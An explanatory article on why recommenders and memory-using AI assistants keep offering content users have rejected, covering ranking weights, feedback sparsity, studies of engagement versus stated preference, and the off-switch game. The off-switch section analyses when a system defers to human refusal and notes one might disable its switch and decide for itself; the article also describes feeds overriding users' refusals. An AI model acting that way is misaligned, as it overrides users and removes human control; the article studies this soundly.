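# Recommenders and AI assistants that over-personalise and do not accept rejection

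## How recommenders learn, and what a user can reject

A recommender is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as videos, posts, products or advertisements. It usually learns more from what people do than from what they tell it, and it offers more of whatever a person seems to like. Some AI assistants now do something similar by storing facts about their users and drawing on them in later conversations. Much of this is useful, but these systems often keep offering something after a user has rejected it. Rejection here means any act by which a user tells a system not to offer something, from pressing a button to saying no in a conversation.

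TikTok users who are tired of weight-loss videos have complained that more appear even after they press "Not interested", according to the Daily Dot. Schuyler Mitchell, an assistant editor at an American magazine, described the same problem with Instagram advertisements in Mother Jones' *Monster of 2025* (2026). Her feed had filled with promotions for GLP-1 drugs, the group of weight-loss medicines that includes Ozempic. She has a history of disordered eating, does not want to lose weight, and had clicked "not interested" many times. She suspects that she lingers on the ads without meaning to, and that the software treats this as interest. Her account alone cannot show whether she is right, but her guess is reasonable given how recommenders work.

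### Retrieval and ranking

A large platform may hold billions of items and has to fill a screen almost at once, so it narrows the choice in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), an engineering paper on training recommenders, describes the usual sequence. Retrieval, also called candidate generation, selects a small subset of the catalogue. Ranking then scores that subset with a model that needs more computation, which engineers train to raise engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order for variety, fairness and revenue. Most descriptions treat re-ranking as a finishing step and call the system two-stage.

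Retrieval works by closeness. The system represents every user and every item as a list of numbers, a vector, and training places users near the items they are likely to want. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) writes the candidates for a user u as

C(u) = {i ∈ I | sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ},

that is, every item i in the catalogue I whose vector f_i has a similarity to the user's vector f_u of at least some threshold τ. Engineers accept a good deal of irrelevant material at this point, because ranking will sort it out later and cannot rescue an item that retrieval missed.

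*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated video app built on the standard design. The app's retrieval stage fetches about 100 candidates from three pools: videos by creators the user follows, the fastest-spreading 1% of all videos, and videos close to the user's interest vector. Its ranking stage then scores each candidate with a weighted sum, w₁ × similarity + w₂ × video quality + w₃ × recency + w₄ × social boost. The designers choose the weights, and so decide how much each factor counts. The code that xAI (2026) published for the social network X has the same outline, with retrieval feeding a single large ranking model. *UNIQUE* (2026) instead trains one model to do both jobs. That model predicts what kind of item the user will interact with next and, separately, how the user will respond to each candidate.

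These stages use two kinds of signal. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, such as by rating an item or pressing "Not interested". The system infers implicit feedback from behaviour, such as watching to the end or skipping. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, note that explicit feedback takes effort, so only a small share of users give it, and that engineers typically read implicit feedback as positive. A recommender therefore has much more evidence about what people look at than about what they refuse.

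Implicit feedback affects retrieval through the user's vector. Watching weight-loss videos moves the vector towards other weight-loss videos, and retrieval keeps fetching similar videos until something moves the vector away. The same behaviour supplies the outcomes that the ranking model learns to predict. Explicit feedback can filter retrieval. Unfollowing an account removes its posts from the followed pool, though in a design with several pools the same posts could return through another. Explicit feedback can also affect ranking. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, pressing "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it. PPC Land (2026) reported that X's ranking model predicts how likely a user is to like, reply, press "not interested", mute, block or report, and that the negative predictions count against the post.

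The effect of a rejection depends on where it enters the system. If it only lowers scores, retrieval keeps supplying similar candidates from a large pool, and ranking has to push down each of them. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes the feed of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, where the ranking model scores hundreds of candidates per request. The engineers keep up to 200 of the best-scoring items that the user did not see and recycle them for later retrieval. When one item is removed from such a queue, a similar one moves up.

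### Following behaviour, or following what someone once said

A feed built on engagement treats attention as a sign of liking, but people often pay attention for other reasons. YouTube's help page *Manage your recommendations & search results* advises people to switch off their watch history while they research a school project on a subject that doesn't interest them. BGR's *Here's How Facebook Decides What Ads To Show You* gives the example of someone who buys a fidget toy for a friend, after which Facebook shows the buyer more fidget toys. Finding TikTok's "not interested" button takes a moment, and The Daily Dot passes on a suggestion that a pause of a couple of seconds before pressing it can itself register as interest.

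Some people learn to change their behaviour to influence what a recommender shows them. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback. In their example, Ariela, a design student whose feeds have grown repetitive, skips quickly past videos of a kind she normally enjoys, hoping for something different. The recommender has no direct way to distinguish this from a change of taste.

Recommenders can instead build on stated preferences, meaning what users say they want. Facebook has begun to roll out a menu, described in Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?*, where users can add topics to an interest list or a "not interested in" list and write in their own words what they would like to see. TikTok has sliders for 12 topics. But users can only state preferences that the menu accepts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) points out that mental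 health is not among TikTok's 12 topics, and Engadget's reporter found that the Instagram version of Meta's menu did not accept a request for fewer ads.

Stated preferences also go out of date. Suppose a woman tells an app in January that she is training for a marathon. By autumn she has injured her knee and given up running, but the app still suggests shoes and race calendars. It is working correctly, because it is still following what she told it in January. An engagement-based feed might well have shown her less about running after a few weeks without clicks. That kind of drift corrects outdated preferences, but it also overrides refusals. Many products now combine stated preferences with engagement data.

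Over-personalisation generally means using what is known about a person where it is irrelevant, unwanted or repetitive. Google engineers use the word more narrowly. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, applies it to an AI assistant that connects unrelated topics. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, calls this "tunnel vision", as when a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary of coffee shops. Mitchell's ads are a worse case because, unlike that user, she had already objected repeatedly through the control provided.

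### What a rejection covers, and for how long

The scope of a rejection is what it covers, and pressing "Not interested" on a weight-loss video leaves that scope unclear. The narrowest scope is a single item, as when someone has already seen the video and does not need it again. YouTube's follow-up menu offers that reason separately from "I don't like the video". A rejection can also cover a source, as when a viewer likes cookery but cannot stand one presenter and chooses "Don't recommend channel". Or it can cover a topic, as when a person recovering from an eating disorder wants no weight-loss material from anybody.

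A user can also reject personalisation itself. A man who shares a tablet with his children may not mind what the feed contains, as long as the recommender stops making inferences from what the household watches. A user may also refuse any advice, like a home cook who asks an assistant to convert a recipe to grams and wants no remarks about butter.

These scopes are easy to confuse, partly because platforms put them side by side. BGR explains that on a Facebook ad, "Hide ad" removes that one ad, "Not interested" makes similar ads less likely, and a further menu blocks the advertiser. YouTube has an option that reads "Not" followed by a topic's name. It reports a video that does not belong under a topic the user has chosen to browse, though it looks like a way to refuse the topic. The difference between refusing personalisation and refusing advice is clearest in advertising. Mint's *Is Instagram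 listening?* warns that switching off personalised ads on Instagram does not reduce the number of ads. On YouTube's home page, a user who deletes and turns off watch history refuses both, because no recommendations appear there.

Rejections with a wider scope are also harder to enforce. A platform can recognise one video or one account without error, but it must detect a topic before it can hold it back. Engadget's *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* found that most platforms with a control for AI-generated content let users reduce it but not block it, and that the labels these controls rely on can disappear when someone edits or re-uploads a file.

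Persistence is how long a rejection stays in force, across pages, sessions and later behaviour. A football fan who has recorded tonight's match wants no scores until tomorrow morning. Someone who has stopped drinking may want no beer advertisements ever again, even after a moment of weakness in which they spend an evening looking at them. A single button cannot express both wishes, so the platform decides how long the rejection lasts. Facebook's "Show less" is temporary, but Meta does not specify for how long. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can ask for more or less of something by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo". The effect lasts three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). That is long enough for the football fan but too short for the person who has stopped drinking, who would also have to make the request publicly. YouTube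 states no period and says only that the feedback "may be used" to tune recommendations.

### Five meanings of "the system ignored me"

From the user's chair, every failed rejection looks alike: the unwanted thing comes back. At least five different events can lie behind it.

A recommender may never record a user's rejection. YouTube offers "Not interested" only on certain pages, and some of its controls only to signed-in users. Someone who scrolls past a video in disgust may wrongly believe that the system has recorded her rejection.

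Alternatively, the system may have recorded the signal but applied it too narrowly. The user meant to reject all weight-loss ads, but the platform removed only one, so ads from other companies still appear. So many companies sell compounded GLP-1 drugs (Mitchell names five whose ads reached her) that this alone could keep a feed full.

When a recommender ranks items by adding up predictions, a high expected watch time can also outweigh a high predicted chance that the user will click "not interested". Social Media Today reported that X's code gives that button a weight of −43 and reporting a post a weight of −234, though other accounts give different figures. These numbers mean little without the positive weights for other actions.

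A rejection can also work and then expire, so that the topic returns after three days or an unstated period. A user who does not know about the time limit will reasonably conclude that the button does nothing.

Last, Mitchell's later behaviour, such as her lingering, may have reversed her rejection. Her reporting may have done so too. For her article, she filled in eligibility quizzes on two weight-loss companies' websites, and BGR notes that activity with companies that advertise on Facebook leads to similar ads there. A system that follows behaviour could treat a journalist checking a product as a customer returning to it.

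The remedy depends on why the rejection failed. If the system never recorded it, the control needs to be better placed. If the system interpreted it too narrowly, the menu needs more options, and if other signals outweighed it, the weights need to change. Expiry and reversal are harder to address, because it must be decided whether what a person said in March should still bind the system in June when her behaviour since then points the other way. Studies that count how often unwanted items return, including the audits of TikTok's button, often cannot show which of these causes is responsible.

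### Assistants that remember

Assistant memory is the store of facts about a user that an AI assistant draws on in later conversations. Google's Gemini can use a user's email, photos, searches and YouTube history if the user connects them. Its wrong inferences about users resemble those of a feed. Woodward gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. The assistant infers that the parent loves golf, when the parent actually loves their son, who plays it.

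A feed just displays an item, whereas an assistant presents its suggestion as advice, sometimes inside the answer to another question. An assistant can also give reasons. Woodward writes that Gemini tries to indicate which personal information it used, and that users can ask when it does not. Knowing the reason lets a user correct it. If concert suggestions are based on a receipt for heavy-metal tickets, for example, she can explain that the tickets were a birthday present for her brother.

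The user can also answer an assistant in words. Woodward gives "I don't like golf" as an example of a correction. Gemini also lets people regenerate a reply without personalisation, which in effect rejects the wider scope for one conversation. Words can express distinctions that buttons can't. "No steakhouses while my sister is visiting" gives a topic and a time limit, and hints at a reason. If the scope is unclear, the assistant can ask. Unlike a feed, it can also argue, or repeat the same advice with a new justification.

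Even a clearly worded correction can affect an answer only if the model receives it with the request. Venkatachary explains that a person's emails and photos are often many times larger than what Gemini can take in at once, so a separate component selects pieces of the record for each request. This is a retrieval step like the one in video recommenders, applied to memories instead of videos, and it can miss a correction. Google lists overlooked corrections among the product's known faults, giving the example of a user who mentions not usually eating steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

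Feeds and assistants are also becoming less separate. Facebook's ranking system uses language models to interpret what users write in its new text box. Meta (2025) also announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see, so a remark to an assistant can now affect a feed in another app.

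## Theory of why a rejection can count for little

A recommender can record a rejection correctly, connect it to the right topic and still put another video on that topic at the top of the feed. Ordinary arithmetic can produce this result without any software fault, and it also shows what engineers would have to change.

### A worked ranking

Suppose a ranking model scores each video as

score = P(watch) − w × P(reject).

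P(watch) is the predicted chance that the user watches the video, P(reject) is the predicted chance that she presses "Not interested", and w is a weight that the engineers choose. Suppose the user has already rejected a topic, and two videos are candidates for the top place. Video A is on that topic, and the model predicts a 0.40 chance of a watch and a 0.02 chance of a rejection. Video B is on a different topic, and the model predicts chances of 0.15 and 0.001.

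If w is 1, A scores 0.38 and B about 0.15. If w is 10, A still leads by 0.20 to 0.14. A is ahead by 0.25 on watching and behind by only 0.019 on rejection, so B overtakes it when w exceeds 0.25 ÷ 0.019, or about 13. For B to rank first, the engineers would have to give one rejection more weight than about 13 watches.

A predicted 2% chance of rejection may be accurate even for a topic the user has already refused, because the model predicts whether she will press the button, not whether she will dislike the video. Suppose she would dislike 60% of videos like A but would press the button for only one in thirty of those she dislikes. The correct prediction would then be 2%. If she decides that the button is useless and stops pressing it, the correct prediction falls further.

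X's published weights show how this might work in practice. A predicted "not interested" has a weight of −43, while Social Media Today lists positive weights of 0.5 for a like, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying a post's link. Relative to likes, w is 86, far above 13, but relative to replies it is below 9. People reply to far fewer posts than they like or watch, however, so the penalty would often outweigh predicted replies too. X also adds up many predictions, and only four of the fifteen actions that PPC Land lists are negative.

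A large weight still has little effect if the predicted chance of rejection it multiplies is very small. If the model estimated A's chance of rejection at 0.002 instead of 0.02, B would overtake A only when w exceeded 250, so even a weight of 86 would leave the rejected topic on top. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noticed the high weight on negative feedback when Twitter (now X) first published its formula in 2023. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he concluded that people could improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the system what they did not want. That advice works only if the predictions change when people press the button, and the model may have few presses to learn from.

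### Few rejections among many views

De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, counted how often people reject videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Their data cover one month in 2022 and include presses of both "Do not recommend" and "Report". Only about 29% of users gave any negative feedback. Of those users, 60% rejected at most one video per thousand they saw, and more than 95% rejected at most one per hundred. The median user in this group watched 4,623 videos during the month, so one rejection per thousand comes to four or five presses, compared with thousands of records of videos watched. Both options take several taps, and most people who dislike a video probably just swipe to the next one.

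Viewing time does not make up for the missing rejections. De Toni and colleagues found that people watched a similar proportion of a video whether or not they rejected it, and some users watched for longer before rejecting. When people rejected a video only on its second appearance, their average viewing time rose from half a second the first time to nearly eleven seconds the second. A model trained on viewing time would count this as growing interest.

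The shortage also limits models designed to use rejections. De Toni and colleagues compared four recommenders, including two that learn from negative as well as positive feedback. Those two were no better at keeping out unwanted videos, which the researchers attribute to the scarcity of negative examples. They propose a statistical filter, conformal risk control, as a remedy. Even when users had rejected a video, Kuaishou sometimes showed it again, and this happened to about 8% of these users.

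Sparsity affects what a model can learn from its users in general, and a related problem, dilution, affects its estimates for individual users. Suppose a system estimates a user's liking for a topic as the share of videos on it that she watches. She has watched 90 of the 100 it has shown her, so the estimate is 0.90. She then rejects the next five, and the system counts each rejection as a video not watched. The estimate falls to 90 ÷ 105, or about 0.86.

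She would have to reject 80 videos in a row to bring the estimate down to 0.5, or the engineers would have to make each of her five rejections count as much as sixteen ordinary views. Real recommenders make more elaborate estimates, but any method that gives every event the same weight will have this problem. Engineers can change the training so that rejections count for more, as Google has done.

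### When more watching leaves the user worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which the fact that a user watches videos like A does not show that A deserves its place. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the result does not depend on greed.

In their opening example, a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without meaning to. The host takes this for enthusiasm and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would move it out of reach.

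In the model, each user combines two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the authors count its preferences as what the user really wants. The user sees a stream of items, and three numbers describe the content:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to System 2, which the model compares with W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
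- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that System 2 still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item appeals to System 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item automatically, whether or not System 2 wants to leave.

A visit starts well. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave but cannot do so until an item fails to tempt System 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. So

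expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit would be negative, System 2 foresees this and the user stays away altogether. Moreishness makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. Take a user for whom W is 1, v̄ is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten videos and would gain 5 from them. Here is what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else:

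| Moreishness p | Videos watched, on average | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform can observe the middle column but not the right one. It therefore observes steady improvement and then a sudden departure, which the authors compare to quitting "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement gives the user no benefit.

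Their main result is more general: whenever the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, the engaging content is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos where a single short one would do is an example of the second case. Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A platform that maximises engagement then does nearly as well for its users as it could. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Moreish content can also be more valuable, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

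A platform cannot tell from session length alone which case it is in, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for other evidence. It could survey users after a visit, or check whether fewer people come while those who do stay longer. It could also insert reminders to take a break. If many users leave as soon as they see one, impulse was probably keeping them there.

The model has no "Not interested" button, but it offers a way to interpret one. Pressing the button usually takes some deliberate effort, so a press is probably better evidence of the user's System 2 preferences than a few more seconds of watching. On this reading, someone who rejects weight-loss videos and then watches one has not contradicted herself, and the platform should not treat her watching it as withdrawing the rejection.

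This interpretation assumes, without attempting a proof, that the reflective self is the real one. But a man who enjoys celebrity gossip might reject it only because he feels he ought to read something better. The model also leaves out habit formation, assumes that the platform draws items independently from an unchanging supply, and requires users to predict accurately how much they will benefit from a visit.

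### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether what Twitter users engage with differs from what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said for each tweet whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

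Overall, participants slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices to the tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small. The political tweets that the ranking chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Engagement was a tolerable guide to what participants wanted overall, but a poor one when tweets provoked them.

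Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the same answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The resulting feed, which might resemble one that gave weight to users' refusals, was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own ranking and contained less hostility between political sides.

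Almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who can refuse whatever they dislike may therefore end up with a feed that mostly agrees with them.

The size of this effect on a live platform is hard to predict. Engagement had already selected about half of the small pool of tweets, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in an earlier national survey. The drawback may also be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties by whether tweets expressed hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

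A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the self-reported values of 715 American X users with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Posts that X's ranking promoted tended to conflict slightly with their values, with a correlation of −0.15.

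Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that offend them, and X gives predicted replies a high weight. The ranking model counts a furious reply as engagement, even if the writer meant it as a rejection. They have not tested this explanation causally, and when they repeated the study, Republicans' feeds matched their values slightly.

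In experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants weight different values, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. But Epstein warns in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that ranking by self-stated values could simply echo people's tastes, much as the alternative Twitter feed did. Buttons on single posts may also be unsuited to expressing some preferences. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged a news feed by its overall balance and variety, a judgement nobody can express by rejecting one post.

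### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that even when a system is trying to help someone, whether it respects her refusals depends on how certain it is about what she wants. The paper studied whether a robot would let a person switch it off, but the same reasoning applies to an assistant whose suggestions a user can refuse.

The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the person. U may be positive or negative, and the robot may be unsure which. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person to allow or refuse it, or drop the idea, which is worth 0.

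For example, an assistant might be deciding whether to add a daily exercise reminder to a user's calendar. It estimates a 70% chance that she would welcome the reminder, a gain of 1, and a 30% chance that it would upset her, a loss of 2. Adding the reminder without asking is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average. If the assistant asks first, and she knows what she wants, it adds the reminder only when she would welcome it, which raises the average value to 0.7.

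Now suppose the assistant is certain that she would welcome the reminder. Adding it is worth 1, and asking is worth at most 1, because the assistant can learn nothing from her answer. If she might refuse by mistake one time in ten, asking is worth only 0.9. A system that is certain of its estimate gains nothing by deferring to a refusal, and it expects to lose something if the person ever refuses by mistake.

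Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of deferring as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U to her, and E is the average over the system's beliefs. They prove that if the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative. It is above zero whenever the system thinks that the action might help and also that it might do harm.

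Most systems are neither certain nor dealing with a perfect judge. In the reminder example, an assistant that is 70% sure should ask as long as the user gives the wrong answer less than about 46% of the time. If it is 95% sure, it should ask only if she is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. For beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the authors obtain

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

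Here π′(U) measures how strongly the person's decision responds to what the action is really worth to her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the system's best guess. Deferring to her becomes more attractive as the system's uncertainty grows and as her decisions become more reliable. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

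These conclusions assume that the system aims only to benefit the person, that she acts at least roughly in line with her own interests, and that her decision is the system's only new evidence about what she wants. These are strong assumptions. A feed that maximises engagement has a different aim, so the theorem gives it no reason to defer. The paper notes that a system with other sources of evidence might disable its switch, gather that evidence and then decide for itself. Recommenders have plenty of other evidence in watch time. The game also has only one round, so it does not show whether a no in March should still count in June.

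*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, because its authors thought the original normal distribution and simple error model were usually unrealistic.

Large amounts of data can also create misplaced certainty. Thousands of observations may justify a recommender's high confidence that a user will watch a video, but they are much weaker evidence of whether she will be glad she did. If the designers treat the two as the same, her rejection will look like a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a system with too little confidence in its estimates becomes less useful, so making it uncertain about everything would not solve the problem.

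### Reasons to discount a rejection

Some discounting of rejections is sensible, because people press buttons by accident, especially on phones. They also reject a video because they have already seen it, or a whole subject because they have had a bad day. A teenager who refuses every jazz recommendation may love jazz at thirty, and a recommender that never suggested jazz again could not detect the change. Milli and colleagues note that economists have often trusted choices over statements for a similar reason, since what people say may not predict what they do.

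How much a system can reasonably discount a rejection depends on how much evidence the rejection provides, and we can estimate this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a system is 90% sure that a user likes a topic. Suppose also that people reject one in a hundred videos on topics they dislike and, by accident or on a whim, one in a thousand on topics they like. A rejection is then ten times as likely if she dislikes the topic as if she likes it. After one rejection, the probability that she likes it falls from 90% to about 47%. After a second it is about 8%, and after a third it is below 1%.

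The running tally described earlier fell only from 0.90 to 0.86 after five rejections because it counted each one as a video not watched. It did not account for how rarely people reject things they like. Rejections are hard for a model to learn from because they are rare, but their rarity can also make each one more informative.

The Bayesian figures assume that each press is independent. Three presses during one bad evening are weaker evidence than three spread over a month, and later watching could reasonably raise the probability again. Still, the possibility of error is a much better reason for caution about one press than for ignoring a dozen. The harm a mistake would do also matters. Wrongly hiding jazz for a month does little harm, but wrongly showing weight-loss videos to someone with an eating disorder may do a great deal, apart from any moral claim her refusal has.

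Platforms may also have commercial reasons to listen to users. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts to rank content can make users more likely to keep coming back.

### From formulas to live feeds

These models do not show what any particular platform does. Platforms rarely publish w and can change it at any time. Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate how moreish any real feed is, and a commercial recommender may be nothing like the ideal helper in the off-switch game.

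Published code is of limited help. Narayanan observed that Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models, which it could not share without violating users' privacy, and that the weights were not in the code itself because engineers adjusted them often. He also warned that doubling a post's score might not double its audience, because users react to what they see and the system then learns from their reactions. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports similar complaints about a newer release. X has since added details of its model settings, filters and core ranking system, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, but outsiders still need experiments to find out what a button does.

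The theory gives one reason to expect those experiments to disagree. Under the simple tally, if a new account has watched nine videos out of ten and then rejects five more, its estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.60. If a long-standing user has watched 900 out of 1,000, five rejections leave the estimate at almost 0.90. The same button, with the same weight, could therefore work well for a researcher's new account and do almost nothing for someone who has used the platform for years.

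## Engineering experiments that train on rejections

For years, engineers trained most retrieval models only on successes. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes how these models learned to predict what a user would watch or click next, leaving rejections to the ranking stage, which let some unwanted videos through. The team, most of them at Google, changed the training so that retrieval would learn from rejections too.

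### A loss for what not to recommend

A model learns by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when its predictions are poor. The usual loss for retrieval is −log p(y|s), where p(y|s) is the model's probability of recommending item y to a user in state s. The state is a vector that summarises her history. The model multiplies it by the item's vector, v_y, and compares the result with the results for all other items:

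p(y|s) = exp(s · v_y) / Σ exp(s · v_y′),

where the sum runs over every item y′ in the catalogue. If she watches y, training raises p. A rejected item does not appear in this loss as something to avoid, so Wang and colleagues added a second term:

L = −Σ_pos r_i log p(y_i|s_i) − Σ_neg w_i log(1 − p(y_i|s_i)).

The first sum covers items that users responded to well, and the second covers items they rejected. The weights r_i and w_i set how much each example counts. Since 1 − p is the probability of not recommending an item, training now also lowers the loss by making the model less likely to recommend rejected items. With w set to 1, a rejected video that the model would recommend with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. One with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01, so training concentrates on the rejected videos the model is most likely to recommend.

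The new term avoids a problem that arises if engineers instead put rejected items into the first sum with a negative weight. Log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, and most probabilities in a huge catalogue are close to zero, so the adjustments at each training step can become enormous.

The team also marked disliked items in the history from which the model computes s. With this input, the model can react to a dislike the user has just given, and the training examples teach it how strongly to react.

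Wang and colleagues tested the change on a short-form content platform with billions of users. On the homepage, the dislike rate fell by 2.44% compared with a model that ignored dislikes, and repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6%. The number of viewers also fell, by 0.14%. In the platform's full-screen feed, the dislike rate fell by 1.1%. These effects are modest, but the platform's ranking stage was already responding to dislikes in both groups, so the experiment measured only what retrieval added.

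A second experiment trained the model on skips, which are far more common than dislikes. The platform's measure of enjoyment rose by 0.4%, and the number of people who used the platform for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%. In the potato-chip model described earlier, people can use a platform for longer without being better off.

### Measuring the response to one rejection

A fall in the overall dislike rate does not show what happens after one person presses the dislike button once. Ordinary logs cannot show this either, because they do not record what the same user would have been shown if she had not pressed it. Suppose a user dislikes a cookery video and then receives fewer cookery videos. She may also have started skipping them, and the skips could explain the fall. Logs can also make the button seem ineffective when it works. If the people who press it are mostly those whose feeds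 are full of cookery, the log may show a lot of cookery after dislikes even if each press reduces the amount.

Wang and colleagues made that missing comparison with simulated users. Each user consumed 49 recommended items, behaving at random. At the fiftieth item, the simulation split into two branches. The user watched the item for a long time in both, but then disliked it in one. The researchers counted how many of the next set of recommendations in each branch came from the same creator or content cluster as the fiftieth item. They ran this 2,000 times for each of several models.

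| How the model used dislikes | Dislike rate on the homepage (live) | Similar recommendations after a dislike, by content / by creator (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | baseline | no reduction |
| In the user's history only | −0.34% (not significant) | −22.7% / −22.8% |
| In the history and in training | −2.44% | −60.8% / −64.1% |

The same model cut similar recommendations by about 60% in the simulation and dislikes by about 2% in the live test. The simulation measured the retrieval model's next output after a dislike, before ranking. The live test counted all dislikes on the homepage, including dislikes of videos on topics that users had never rejected before. Neither figure shows whether the response lasted until the following week.

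Later work has tried giving rejections a larger role in the model. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev, 2025) describes a model with one network trained on the items each person liked and another trained on those they disliked. In tests on four sets of past data, the model separated liked from disliked items better than its rivals did, but it sometimes became worse at finding items people liked. On Amazon toy reviews, the separation improved by up to 33%, while the model became 8% to 12% worse at finding liked items. The system uses only the network trained on likes to make recommendations. Dislikes affect that network during training, so a new rejection would have no direct effect until the engineers retrained it.

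### How X weighs a predicted rejection

After retrieval, the ranking stage can give a rejection more or less weight. X's early code releases contained mostly a demonstration model, but on 13 August 2026 X added the weights it uses in production, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* by the Russian security editor Antipov (2026). The weights cited earlier, about −43 for "not interested" and 0.5 for a like, come from that release. By early December they were −55.72 and 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which the commentator Mick interprets the latest code.

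Mick describes this as a rising penalty. It rose relative to copying a post's link, which kept its weight of 20, but fell relative to likes, from about 86 likes to 79. Any figure for X's button should therefore include the date when it applied.

The weights also don't rank actions by severity. In August a mute counted for −58.8 and a block for only −31.2, although blocking someone is usually the stronger act. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through the August code, this is partly because the weights also compensate for how often people take each action. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. The day after the release, X added a comment explaining that each weight multiplies a predicted probability, and that on average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

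Even small probabilities can determine where a post ranks. With the August weights, a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025 to a post's score, while a 0.1% chance of "not interested" subtracts 0.043. If posts have negative predictions that outweigh their positive ones, the code compresses their scores into a narrow band just above zero, below all other posts.

Some rejections on X don't depend on this calculation. Before ranking, the system removes posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted and posts that contain words she has muted. Someone who wants no weight-loss posts can therefore expect muting "Ozempic" to work better than pressing "not interested", although muting won't remove posts that don't contain the word.

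The code also suggests two reasons the button could seem broken. Antipov reports that X counts a negative response for ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed, so rejecting a post that a friend sent may do little. X can also reuse a scored list of candidates for three minutes, so a user who presses the button and refreshes at once may see posts scored before she pressed it.

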